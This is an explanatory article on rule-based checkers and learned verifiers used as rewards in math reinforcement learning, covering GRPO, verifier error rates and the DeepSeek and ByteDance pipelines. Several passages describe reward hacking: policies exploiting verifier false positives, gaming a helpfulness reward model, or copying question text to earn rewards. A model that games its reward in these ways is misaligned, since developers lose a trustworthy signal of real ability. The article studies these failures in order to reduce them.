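# Rule-based checkers and learned verifiers as rewards for math reasoning

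## What does a verifier do in math training, and what can it get wrong?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a machine can check. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts a problem. A verifier compares the attempt with a stored reference answer to determine the reward, and the training algorithm makes rewarded attempts more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe. It took the usual set-up for learning from human preferences and replaced the reward model, a neural network that scores responses, with a verification function. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described a large improvement from reinforcement learning with no prior fine-tuning on worked solutions. The company's R1-Zero model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of the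 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Mathematics suits the method because its problem sets come with short answers. Many developers train on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. In both, a reference answer is typically fewer than two words long, according to *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025). Comparing even such short answers is harder than it looks, so some developers use a second language model instead of a program. Both programs and models make mistakes, and the policy learns from their verdicts whether or not they are right.

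### The training loop

A training step starts with a batch of problems and their reference answers. The policy samples several responses to each problem, with enough randomness that they differ. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 problems per step, or 512 in all. DeepSeek used a fixed template to instruct the policy to reason before answering, and the policy had to give the final answer to a math problem in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it.

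The verifier then gives each response a reward, normally 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. DeepSeek added a separate reward for enclosing the reasoning in the right tags, but the correctness reward did not depend on what the reasoning contained.

The last step is to update the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used. GRPO derives from Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the responses to the same problem as its baseline. Each response gets a number called its advantage, which is positive if its reward is above the average and negative if it is below. The update makes the tokens (word fragments) in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.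 To limit the change, the algorithm clips the ratio between new and old probabilities, and a penalty can keep the policy close to an earlier version of itself. The loop then repeats with new responses from the updated policy.

### Programs, models and a confusion of names

A rule-based checker is a program that extracts the final answer, normalises it by removing the notational differences its programmers foresaw, and tests whether it equals the reference answer. It takes little compute, but it can reject correct answers written in notation they didn't foresee. In one example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the reference answer to a geometry problem was π/4, and the checker rejected the policy's answer of 45°, which is the same angle.

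A learned verifier is a language model that receives the reference answer and the policy's answer, and often the problem as well, and judges whether the two answers agree. A discriminative verifier gives its verdict directly. A generative verifier first writes out its reasoning, such as a conversion of 45 degrees into radians, and then gives the verdict. This reasoning can help when an equivalence is hard to recognize, but it takes extra computing time, and the policy's answer can influence it. A hybrid verifier runs a rule-based checker first and sends the answers it rejects to a learned verifier.

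A neural reward model usually scores a response without a reference answer, so it has to estimate whether the solution is good. A process reward model does this for each step of the solution. The original GRPO experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model, although its training data was based on rule-based judgements of the answers.

The literature often uses "verifier" both for models that see the ground-truth answer and for models that don't, which causes confusion. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models that judge a solution from the problem and the solution alone. The "verifier" in *ScalePRM* (2025) also works without ground-truth answers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges that do receive a reference answer, distinguishes the two kinds by their inputs. A reference-free reward model computes R(q,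 r) from a question q and a response r, while a reference-based one computes R(q, gt, r), where gt is the ground-truth answer.

Having the reference answer changes the judge's task. In one problem from Zhang and colleagues' paper, a man cancels a $60 cable package and replaces it with Netflix at $10 and a bundle of two other services that cost $10 each, with 20% off the bundle. The solution being judged treats $10 as the price of both services together, so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and gives his saving as $42 instead of $34. A discriminative reward model gave this solution a score of 0.999 for correctness. To catch the mistake without a reference answer, a judge has to reread the problem and redo the calculation, as Zhang and colleagues' own generative model did step by step. A judge with the reference answer only has to compare 42 with 34.

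Zhang and colleagues also supplied a reference solution to the model that wrote critiques for their training data, because it made errors easier to point out. Yan and colleagues measured the effect of withholding the reference answer from language-model judges, and found that performance fell by roughly 5 to 18%. Poor results from a reward model that works without references therefore do not show that a learned verifier, which has a reference, will also perform poorly. The reference makes the verifier's task easier but does not make the verifier safe, because it is still a neural network reading text that the policy wrote.

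### Two kinds of error

A verifier can reject a correct answer, like the 45° above, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, defines both errors relative to the reward that the designer intended. The false-positive rate is the probability that the verifier gives a reward of 1 when the intended reward was 0, and the false-negative rate is the probability that it gives 0 when the intended reward was 1. Gupta and Joshi find that in math, rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while learned verifiers tend to err by accepting wrong ones, with exceptions.

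Researchers also report precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. Recall is one minus the false-negative rate. Precision carries over less well from one set of responses to another because it depends on how often the policy is right. For example, suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 responses are correct, it accepts 450 correct and 10 wrong, a precision of about 98%. On hard problems where only 50 of the 1,000 are correct, the same verifier accepts 45 correct and 19 wrong, and precision drops to about 70%. Precision measured in a static evaluation, meaning a test on a fixed set of responses, therefore carries over to training only if the policy succeeds about as often during training and makes similar mistakes.

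A verifier's mistakes may well change during training, because training changes the policy in response to the verdicts. If some feature of a wrong answer reliably earns a reward, responses with that feature become more common. Huang and colleagues describe reward hacking as the policy exploiting specific patterns that deceive the reward system and bring artificially high rewards, which can happen without any intention. GRPO can only reinforce responses the policy has produced, so the pattern also has to appear in the policy's own samples. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. If a verifier accepts one wrong answer in fifty at random, its errors contain no such pattern for the policy to learn.

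Srivastava and Aggarwal, in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), write that RLVR "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking". They argue that a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker. This argument is much weaker for math answers. A proof checker examines every step of a formal proof, whereas an answer checker examines a few characters at the end of a long text, and a learned verifier is itself a model that can make mistakes. The survey also acknowledges that a policy may find solutions that pass verification but fail to generalise.

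Training reward alone cannot reveal reward hacking, since it rises whether the policy is getting better at mathematics or at exploiting the verifier's errors. Researchers therefore also track an oracle reward, which is the reward a more trusted judge would have given. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training problems at each saved checkpoint, generated responses and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge them. They treated a widening gap between the training reward and the oracle reward as a sign of hacking. Because GPT-4o can also make mistakes, they compared its verdicts with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples and found high agreement, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that discounts agreement by chance) of 0.93. However, that check covered ordinary responses, and a policy under training may produce more unusual ones.

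### What one wrong verdict does to a group of eight

GRPO turns rewards into advantages with a short formula. For response i in a group of G responses,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where r is the reward and std is the standard deviation within the group. With rewards of 1 and 0, everything depends on the fraction of responses that the verifier accepts, which *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) denotes by q. The mean is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so each accepted response gets √((1 − q)/q) and each rejected one gets −√(q/(1 − q)).

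Suppose the policy writes eight responses and two are correct. A perfect verifier accepts only those two, so q is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the six wrong ones gets about −0.58. The table shows how verifier errors change these numbers.

| Group of eight responses | Each accepted response | Each rejected response |
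|---|---|---|
| Two correct, both accepted | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Two correct, one of them rejected | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Two correct, both accepted, plus one wrong accepted | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| None correct, one wrong accepted | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Eight correct, one of them rejected | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| All accepted, or all rejected | 0 | 0 |

When the verifier rejects one of two correct responses, that response's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, and the update pushes the policy away from it just as it does from the six wrong ones. The other correct response's advantage rises to +2.65. The policy still learns to solve the problem, but it also learns to prefer the way of writing the answer that the verifier accepted.

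A group with no correct responses and one false positive gives the same two numbers. The wrong answer gets +2.65, more than either correct answer received in the faultless case. The algorithm can't distinguish the two groups because it receives only the rewards. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. A false positive has less effect when the group also contains correct answers. In the third row, it gets +1.29 and lowers the two correct responses to the same value.

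Dividing by the standard deviation produces much of this leverage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the division gives larger advantages to problems on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. A lone false positive on a problem that the policy cannot yet solve therefore gets a large positive advantage, and a lone false negative on a problem that it has mastered gets a large negative one, such as the −2.65 for a correct answer in the fifth row. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, leaves the division out. The lone accepted wrong answer would then get +0.875, against +0.75 for each correct answer in the faultless case, a far smaller premium than with the division. The exact values also depend on how a program computes the standard deviation, which *OR Else* (2026) notes as one influence on the estimate. The table divides by eight;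 dividing by seven, as statisticians do for a sample, would change 1.73 to 1.62 and 2.65 to 2.47 but leave the pattern the same.

If the verifier rejects every correct answer, all eight rewards are 0 and so are all eight advantages. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The group then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, just as if the policy could not solve the problem, and the computing time spent on its eight responses is wasted. This is a realistic risk because the verifier compares all eight responses with the same reference answer, and their final answers are often written in the same style.

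### Correctness is a choice

All these definitions assume that someone has decided what the reward should track. In most math training, a response counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference. A response that reduces 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, so every verifier that checks only the answer accepts it. That is correct by the usual standard, but Gupta and Joshi point out that it is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning. GRPO with a single reward per response gives every token in the response the same advantage, so it reinforces the invalid cancellation as much as the correct answer.

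DeepSeek deliberately placed no constraints on the reasoning because its researchers suspected that human-defined patterns of thought would limit what the policy could discover. Comparing answers also makes training depend on the answer key being correct. If the reference answer is wrong, even a verifier that compares perfectly will reward responses that repeat the mistake and reject correct ones.

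## Why did some developers avoid neural reward models, and why did others use learned verifiers?

DeepSeek used a trained reward model in its first GRPO experiments in 2024 but had stopped using one for math by January 2025. According to the contribution list in *DeepSeek-R1*, Junxiao Song, who proposed GRPO, also introduced the company's rule-based rewards for math. *Nature* published the method later in 2025, and a Nature Asia press release (2025) presented it as a way to reduce the human input needed for training.

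ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, describes two learned verifiers for math answers in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report on its reasoning model of that name. It gives resistance to reward hacking as one advantage of the more elaborate verifier. DeepSeek had avoided neural reward models because policies exploit them, but its evidence concerned models that score a response without a reference answer. ByteDance's verifiers always had one, which explains much of the disagreement.

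### What DeepSeek objected to

DeepSeek wrote that it used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they score the outcome or each step, because it had observed that they "are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". It also wrote that retraining them takes substantial computing resources and complicates the training pipeline. When a policy learns to exploit a reward model, the developer can collect the offending responses and retrain the reward model to reject them, but the policy may then learn to exploit another weakness. Each round of retraining takes computing time and interrupts training, while a program that compares answers does not need to be retrained.

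The case of reward hacking that DeepSeek documents comes from outside mathematics. The company also wanted R1 to be helpful in ordinary conversation, where there is no answer key, so it trained a reward model for helpfulness. It had DeepSeek-V3, another of its models, compare pairs of responses four times each in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. When DeepSeek trained a policy against the resulting reward model, the reward rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. The company therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage.

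This is a clear case of reward hacking, but it is weak evidence about math answers. The helpfulness model had to predict which response a judge would prefer, and a policy may not be able to exploit a verifier that only compares two short answers.

DeepSeek also lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and names three problems. It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. It is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labelling may give poor results and people cannot label enough steps by hand. Finally, DeepSeek writes that using a model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", citing Gao and colleagues. The first two problems would remain even if no policy ever exploited a reward model, but they do not affect a verifier that judges only final answers. DeepSeek cautions that its failures do not show the approach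 to be unworkable.

### Where DeepSeek used a learned verifier itself

After the first stage of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek used the policy to generate data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples. It sampled several responses to each problem and kept only the correct ones. The previous stage had included only problems that a program could check. DeepSeek now added others, and for some of these it had DeepSeek-V3 judge the policy's answer against the reference answer. It collected about 600,000 reasoning examples in this stage.

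DeepSeek-V3 acted as a generative verifier. An example prompt included instructions to explain its analysis in detail and then classify the answer as correct or incorrect. Under this prompt, an answer counted as correct only if both its reasoning and its conclusion agreed with the reference.

A learned verifier is less risky as a filter for fine-tuning data than as a reward in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to judge a set of responses, kept the ones that passed and fine-tuned a model on them. Any wrong answers that DeepSeek-V3 accepted entered the training data, but the policy was not then updated thousands of times against the same judge, which could have taught it to produce more of them.

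In its key findings, DeepSeek goes further than this limited use and describes two methods as robust against reward hacking: rule-based rewards, and language models that check an answer against a predefined correct one. It considers the language models particularly effective when the answer is short and well defined, such as a phrase or a single sentence, and less suitable for open-ended writing. Most math answers in training sets are short and well defined.

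The report therefore provides weak support for the view that no neural network should judge math answers, although readers could easily take that view from its remarks on limitations. In those remarks, DeepSeek warns that rewards assigned by a model instead of predefined rules become easier to exploit as training goes on, and it makes no exception for models with a reference answer. DeepSeek does not reconcile this warning with its endorsement, which it bases on what it calls its investigations to date and presents without error rates.

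### ByteDance's two verifiers

ByteDance argued that language models could judge a wider range of problems than rule-based systems could. Its Seed-Verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer. It follows principles written by people and returns YES if the two answers are essentially equivalent and NO otherwise. ByteDance defined equivalence as having the same mathematical meaning, so different wording or notation should not matter.

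The Seed-Thinking-Verifier does the same job but reasons at length before its verdict. ByteDance trained it by treating verification as a problem with a checkable answer, since a verdict is either right or wrong, and it mixed this task with other mathematical reasoning tasks during training. The company says that the new verifier greatly reduced three problems with the Seed-Verifier:

- The policy could find loopholes that earned a reward without real understanding, and detailed reasoning made this harder.
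- The Seed-Verifier gave inconsistent verdicts on equivalent answers in different formats. It might accept 524288 as a match for 2¹⁹ on one occasion and reject it on another.
- It failed on unusual cases that needed closer analysis.

ByteDance reported the accuracy of both verifiers on the training data and on 456 examples that people had labelled.

| Verifier | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on 456 labelled examples |
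|---|---|---|
| Seed-Verifier | over 98% | 82.7% |
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | over 99% | 99.3% |

On the labelled examples, these figures correspond to about 79 mistakes for the Seed-Verifier and about three for the Seed-Thinking-Verifier. ByteDance had chosen these examples from cases that the Seed-Verifier could not handle stably. The test therefore shows that the new verifier fixed the old one's known weaknesses, but not whether it has weaknesses of its own, because nobody selected examples on which it struggled. On the training data, which nobody had selected for difficulty, both verifiers scored above 98%.

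Accuracy also combines false positives with false negatives. The problem with 2¹⁹ denies the policy some rewards it deserves, but the policy cannot exploit it to get wrong answers rewarded. The claim about reward hacking depends on how many wrong answers each verifier accepts and whether a policy can learn to write such answers, and the accuracy figures measure neither. Huang and colleagues found that simple adversarial patterns fooled generative verifiers much more easily than discriminative ones, which counts against the plausible idea that written reasoning protects a verifier.

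ByteDance acknowledged that the Seed-Thinking-Verifier's reasoning uses a significant amount of GPU resources, but wrote that it believed precise and robust rewards were worth this. That belief is a judgement about priorities rather than a measured result. The company also kept using the Seed-Verifier, which needs less compute. According to its account of the training data, this verifier judged responses, and the company also used it to select worked solutions for supervised fine-tuning.

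### Exploitation, computing cost and engineering work

Developers often give several reasons together for avoiding neural judges, as DeepSeek did, but the reasons are independent. The compute needed to run a verifier is a separate problem from the risk that it accepts wrong answers or that a policy exploits it, so solving one would not necessarily solve the other.

Some researchers thought rule-based checkers could not be exploited at all. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper on PRIME, a training method that uses process rewards, calls exact match unhackable. That is true in the sense that no output can make a string comparison treat 42 as equal to 34, but a policy can still earn the reward through a lucky guess or invalid reasoning.

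Gupta and Joshi also cite PRIME for the finding that an offline process reward model, which the developer trains beforehand and then leaves unchanged, loses accuracy as reinforcement learning goes on. This can happen even when the policy doesn't exploit the reward model, because the policy's responses gradually become less like the ones the reward model learned from. Retraining the reward model on new responses can help with both problems, but DeepSeek wanted to avoid that expense.

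The computation needed for judging depends on the number of responses and the size of the judge. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each, or about 5.3 million responses across mathematics, code and other subjects. A generative verifier would have to write an analysis of every response it judged. DeepSeek gave its helpfulness reward model the same architecture as R1, which has 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of them active for each token. Using a judge of that size on every response would add a great deal of computation.

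A smaller verifier that checks fewer responses adds much less training time. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a hybrid verifier whose learned part had 1.5 billion parameters, and this added 25.7% to the training time. That figure is specific to their set-up and would be higher with a larger verifier or a rule-based checker that rejected more answers. They also limited most of their comparison of verifiers to models of up to 7 billion parameters, for practical reasons of scale.

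Rule-based checkers can also be slow. DeepSeek's module for rule-based rewards loaded no models into GPU memory, but it took a long time to run, so the company's engineers ran it alongside other work to reduce waiting. The module also ran code the policy wrote for programming problems, which probably took longer than comparing math answers.

A rule-based checker makes a training system simpler to engineer because there are fewer networks to coordinate. GRPO had already removed the network that estimates expected reward. Using a rule-based checker removes the reward model too, leaving only the policy and an earlier copy of it for comparison. DeepSeek's system moved models out of GPU memory when a phase of the training step had finished with them, so each network the company left out saved memory and meant one fewer model to move.

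Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) also present simplicity as an advantage in *Kimi k1.5*. They report that their model, from Moonshot AI, matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks without process reward models, value functions or Monte Carlo tree search, a method for exploring many partial solutions. Their argument applies to models that score individual steps, but not to a learned verifier for final answers, which adds only one network and requires no step labels or search.

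The engineering argument against neural reward models is stronger for DeepSeek's R1-Zero than for R1. The R1 pipeline included reward models for helpfulness and safety, so its engineers had already built the infrastructure to run them. By not using one for math, they avoided having to retrain another reward model whenever the policy learned to exploit a weakness in it.

Rule-based checkers also take time to build and improve. Huang and colleagues point out that writing a comprehensive set of rules is slow and requires expertise, and that even careful rules can fail to match equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". *MiroMind-M1* (2025), a report on an openly published math model, describes how its developers tried to improve their math verifier, for which they refer to Hugging Face's Math-Verify library. They reworked it into a cascade of gradually stricter checks.

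They wanted efficiency as well as accuracy, and worried that a policy trained on unreliable rewards may revise solutions that are already valid or add reasoning steps of little value. They report that the more accurate verifier helped training, and that their 32-billion-parameter model reasoned more briefly than Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, a comparable model from another developer. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison does not isolate the verifier's effect.

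### Choosing problems to suit the checker

A developer can largely avoid choosing between programs and models by training only on problems that a program can check. DeepSeek's math set for reinforcement learning contained 26,000 problems, from regional contests to international Olympiads, and each had a number, an expression or an equation as its answer. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference, and two valid proofs of the same theorem may share almost no lines. Olympiads include many proof problems, so this rule excludes a large part of competition mathematics.

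Developers can also rewrite problems. ByteDance modified some of its math problems so that the answers would be integers whenever possible. Competitions often do this by asking for a number derived from the answer. When the answer to a problem is 3/8, a policy might write 3/8, 0.375 or 37.5%, and a rule-based checker has to recognize all three. If the problem instead says that the answer is m/n in lowest terms and asks for m + n, the only correct response is 11, and a simple comparison is enough.

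The rewriting gives the policy a hint that the answer is a fraction. It also lets some wrong answers through, because a policy that mistakenly arrives at 4/7 will also report 11 and earn the reward. These coincidences are probably rare and hard for a policy to exploit, since it would need a wrong fraction with the right sum. For a developer worried about false negatives, the rewriting is often still worthwhile.

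Multiple-choice questions are even easier to check, but a policy can guess the answer. With four options, a random guess earns the reward a quarter of the time. DeepSeek accepted this risk for its science problems, which were all multiple choice with four to eight options. ByteDance converted its multiple-choice questions into ones with short written answers so that guessing would no longer work. The same short answer can be written in more than one way, so a learned verifier is useful here even to a developer that prefers integer answers.

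ByteDance also used its own language model to select problems by difficulty. The model generated several responses to each problem, and ByteDance removed the problem if all of them were correct. During reinforcement learning, it dropped problems on which the policy's responses were all correct or all wrong, because they provide no useful signal. DAPO, a training algorithm from the same company, applies a similar filter. Gupta and Joshi describe it as removing groups in which every response has the same reward.

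This kind of filter can hide a verifier's mistakes from the developer. If the verifier rejects every correct response to a problem because of how the answer is written, the recorded accuracy is zero and the filter removes the problem as too hard. The remaining training problems are those whose answers the verifier can match.

ByteDance also checked the reference answers by having strong reasoning models answer each question several times. It suspected an error when the models agreed with one another but not with the reference, or when they disagreed with the reference after very little reasoning. Human experts then checked the suspect problems. ByteDance started with several hundred thousand competition-grade problems, over 80% of them in mathematics, and ended with a training set of 100,000 problems in mathematics and science.

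ByteDance also favoured simple answers in testing. It built BeyondAIME, a benchmark of 100 new problems at least as difficult as the hardest in the AIME, and made every answer an integer to simplify and stabilize the evaluation. It avoided trivial answers that a model might guess, such as numbers that appear in the problem statement. A high score on such a benchmark shows that a model can solve hard problems with integer answers, but is weaker evidence that it can solve problems whose answers are intervals, matrices or long expressions. Training sets that favour integers also give a policy little practice with those kinds of answers.

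*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) favors learned verifiers for these harder problems. It compared Math-Verify with 13 model-based verifiers on 168 examples, and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B reached 95.24% agreement (160 of 168). Math-Verify was at a disadvantage because the researchers deliberately sampled cases in which it disagreed with a judge based on OpenAI's o3. The result therefore does not show how often Math-Verify errs on ordinary problems.

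The researchers recommend a general-purpose language model over one fine-tuned for verification, at least for training on their own problem collection. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with different verifiers, GPT-OSS-120B produced the best results, and a fine-tuned verifier produced worse results than Math-Verify. The recommended verifier is about thirty times the size of the policy, so a developer who follows this advice gets a wider choice of problems but needs a lot of computing power.

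## How does a rule-based checker compare answers, and how often does it reject correct ones?

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers on ordinary training problems. The checkers rejected between 5% and 22% of a strong policy's correct answers, depending on the checker and the problem set, and almost never accepted a wrong one. Two other studies report figures that look much worse, largely because they measure something different.

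### From a response to a verdict

A checker first has to find the final answer, which is usually in a box. In LaTeX, the markup language for typesetting formulas, a box is written `\boxed{...}`. The program finds the last box in the response, since earlier ones may hold intermediate results, and extracts its contents. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier*, the documentation of one such checker, lists a separate function for each of these steps, then one that normalises the answer and several that compare it with the reference answer. The function that finds the box returns nothing if the response has none.

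Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* is less strict about answer format. According to its documentation, the program applies a series of search patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the program tries the last match first. It keeps the first match that it can convert into a mathematical expression.

The program then normalises the answer. It might delete spaces and units, or replace `\dfrac`, the command for a large fraction, with the ordinary `\frac`. The rules are often very specific. An evaluation script on Hugging Face's site, *HRA / llama /inference /util.py*, turns a/b into `\frac{a}{b}` and repairs `\frac1{72}`, which is missing a pair of brackets. According to a comment in the code, it cannot repair `\frac{72}1`. Another rule changes 0.5 to one half, but only if the whole answer is exactly "0.5".

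A checker usually starts with the fastest test, checking whether the two normalised strings are the same. Suppose the reference answer is 3/4 and the policy wrote 6/8. The strings differ, but both convert to 0.75, so a checker that compares numbers accepts the answer. It normally allows a small difference, called the tolerance, because decimals are often rounded.

A checker can't compare answers as numbers if the reference answer is x² + x and the policy wrote x(x + 1). Many checkers handle such cases with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. SymPy subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies the result, and if it reaches 0, the two are equal. Math-Verify also has procedures for sets, intervals and matrices, so it can match {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} to {1, 2, 3, 4}.

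Simplifying a complicated expression can take so long that it would hold up training, so checkers set a time limit. The default is 30 seconds in CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier*, which runs Math-Verify inside a larger framework. Some checkers reject an answer when time runs out, so a correct answer can lose its reward just because it was slow to simplify.

### How the common checkers differ

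The Verl checker comes with the open-source training framework Verl. Huang and colleagues describe the checker as relatively simple, based mainly on string matching and unable to interpret LaTeX as mathematics. The Qwen-Math checker, which began as part of the evaluation code for Alibaba's Qwen models, does interpret LaTeX. Math-Verify, which appeared later, also interprets LaTeX, with some differences in the details. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *TinyV* that the Prime checker also tests whether LaTeX expressions are equivalent. They name Verl as one of the frameworks that use the Prime checker, so a developer who trains with Verl is not necessarily using the Verl checker.

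The choice of checker can change a score considerably. In Hugging Face's own comparison on the MATH problems, an older evaluation program gave a score of 8.0%, the Qwen evaluator 12.9% and Math-Verify 13.3%. Hugging Face presents this as evidence that Math-Verify is the most accurate, but a checker that accepted wrong answers would also give a higher score.

Math-Verify is also designed to reject some correct answers. If the reference answer is the inequality 1 < x < 2 and the policy gives the interval (1, 2), the library accepts it, but if the reference is the interval and the policy gives the inequality, the library rejects it. Hugging Face explains that a policy asked to solve an inequality could otherwise learn to copy the inequality from the question and get the reward. Developers can turn this check off.

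Hugging Face also recommends stricter settings for training rewards than for evaluation. With the stricter settings, for example, the library doesn't repair malformed operators, because the policy should learn to write valid LaTeX. Error rates measured with evaluation settings may therefore understate how often mathematically correct answers go unrewarded in training.

### Two correct answers that failed

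Huang and colleagues give two examples of correct answers that a rule-based checker rejected. In the first, the problem was to count the points where the diagonals of a convex polygon with n sides cross, given that no three diagonals meet at one point inside. Any four corners determine exactly one crossing, so the answer is the number of ways to choose four corners from n. The reference answer was C(n, 4), written as a C with a subscript n and a superscript 4. The policy had written the same quantity out in full:

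C(n, 4) = n! / (4!(n − 4)!) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) / 24

For a hexagon, the reference and the policy's formula both give 15. The strings have almost nothing in common, and the checker can't compare them numerically while n is unknown. Symbolic comparison could succeed, but only if the program interprets C as a number of combinations. Under the usual LaTeX conventions, the reference is a variable Cₙ raised to the fourth power, and subtracting the policy's formula from that does not give 0. A programmer could add a rule for the notation, but the checker might then misread problems in which C is a variable.

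In the second example, the checker compared 45°, the angle from the start of this account, with π/4. The problem gives two acute angles α and β with sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10, and asks for β. The identity for the sine of a difference gives sin β = 1/√2, so β is 45 degrees, or π/4 radians. If a checker deletes the degree sign as though it were a unit, it compares 45 with about 0.785.

Converting degrees to radians would fix this case, since 45 × π/180 = π/4. But if a problem asks for an angle in degrees, its reference answer may be the bare number 45, and a checker that converts would reject 45°. Whether to convert depends on the question, but these checkers compare only the two answers.

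### Recall on ordinary training problems

To measure how common such failures are, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four training sets: MATH and the newer DeepScaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1. They collected two responses to each problem, drawn from a pool of four models of different strength, for 8,000 in total. GPT-4o labelled each response as correct or incorrect by comparing its extracted answer with the reference. Because GPT-4o didn't judge the whole response, the test mainly covers mistakes in comparing answers and may miss mistakes in extracting them.

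The researchers then ran the three checkers on the responses from the strongest of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table gives each checker's recall, the share of correct answers it accepted.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

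In their introduction, Huang and colleagues report that rule-based verifiers have an average recall of 86%, meaning they reject 14% of correct responses. That figure matches only the Verl checker. The two checkers that interpret LaTeX averaged 92% and 93%, so a developer could halve false negatives by switching from Verl's string matching to Math-Verify.

Some of the remaining errors may come from labelling mistakes. GPT-4o agreed least with the human annotators on Skywork-OR1, where the checkers also did worst, though Cohen's kappa was still 0.91. Labelling mistakes could account for a few percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain all of a 12% or 22% false-negative rate.

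Recall also fell as the policy became stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on responses from the two models trained to reason at length, and was higher for the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. Recall is measured only on correct responses, which for a weak policy come mostly from easy problems with simple answers. A stronger policy adds correct answers to harder problems, often in more complicated notation, so recall can fall even if the checker treats each problem exactly as before.

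The strongest policy in this test dates from January 2025 and is far weaker than current models, so recall on the same problem sets could now be lower. The checkers have also changed. The version list in piwheels' *math-verify* (2026) shows 17 releases of that library between January 2025 and January 2026. Nobody has repeated the full comparison with a current policy and the latest version of each checker.

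### When 38% means 9%

Xu and colleagues looked for false negatives on a much larger scale. They had a 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek series answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified four times. From more than a million responses, they kept the roughly 226,000 with a boxed answer that the Prime checker had rejected. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then judged these answers again, and a response counted as a false negative only if both considered it correct.

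By this test, about 87,000 (38.5%) of the rejected responses were correct. Xu and colleagues reviewed 200 of them by hand and agreed with the models on 199. The count is conservative because it leaves out any correct answer that either model failed to recognize.

According to the paper's abstract, over 38% of "model-generated responses" suffer from false negatives, but that percentage covers only responses the checker had already rejected. The 87,000 false negatives are less than 9% of all the responses, which number more than a million.

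The false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects. Neither percentage measures this, but the counts set a lower limit on it. If the checker rejected 226,000 of about a million responses, it accepted at most about 774,000. Even if all of those were correct, the Prime checker's recall would be 774,000 out of 861,000 correct responses, or about 90%. The real figure is lower, because some responses had no box and some accepted answers may have been wrong. This is close to what Huang and colleagues found for the other checkers, so the two papers conflict much less than they appear to.

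The share of a checker's rejections that are mistaken depends heavily on how often the policy answers correctly. For example, a checker might accept 90% of correct answers and no wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 responses are correct, it rejects 50 correct answers and 500 wrong ones, so 9% of its rejections are mistakes. If 900 are correct, the same checker rejects 90 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, so 47% are mistakes.

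Huang and colleagues' data also allow a rough estimate of how many of Math-Verify's rejections were mistakes. They tested a baseline that guessed at random on the answers Math-Verify had rejected, and on average 17% of the answers it accepted were correct. Random guessing should accept correct answers in proportion to how common they are, so about one in six of the rejected answers was probably correct. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on random guesses, but it is well below the 38.5% that Xu and colleagues found for Prime, on different problems and with a different policy.

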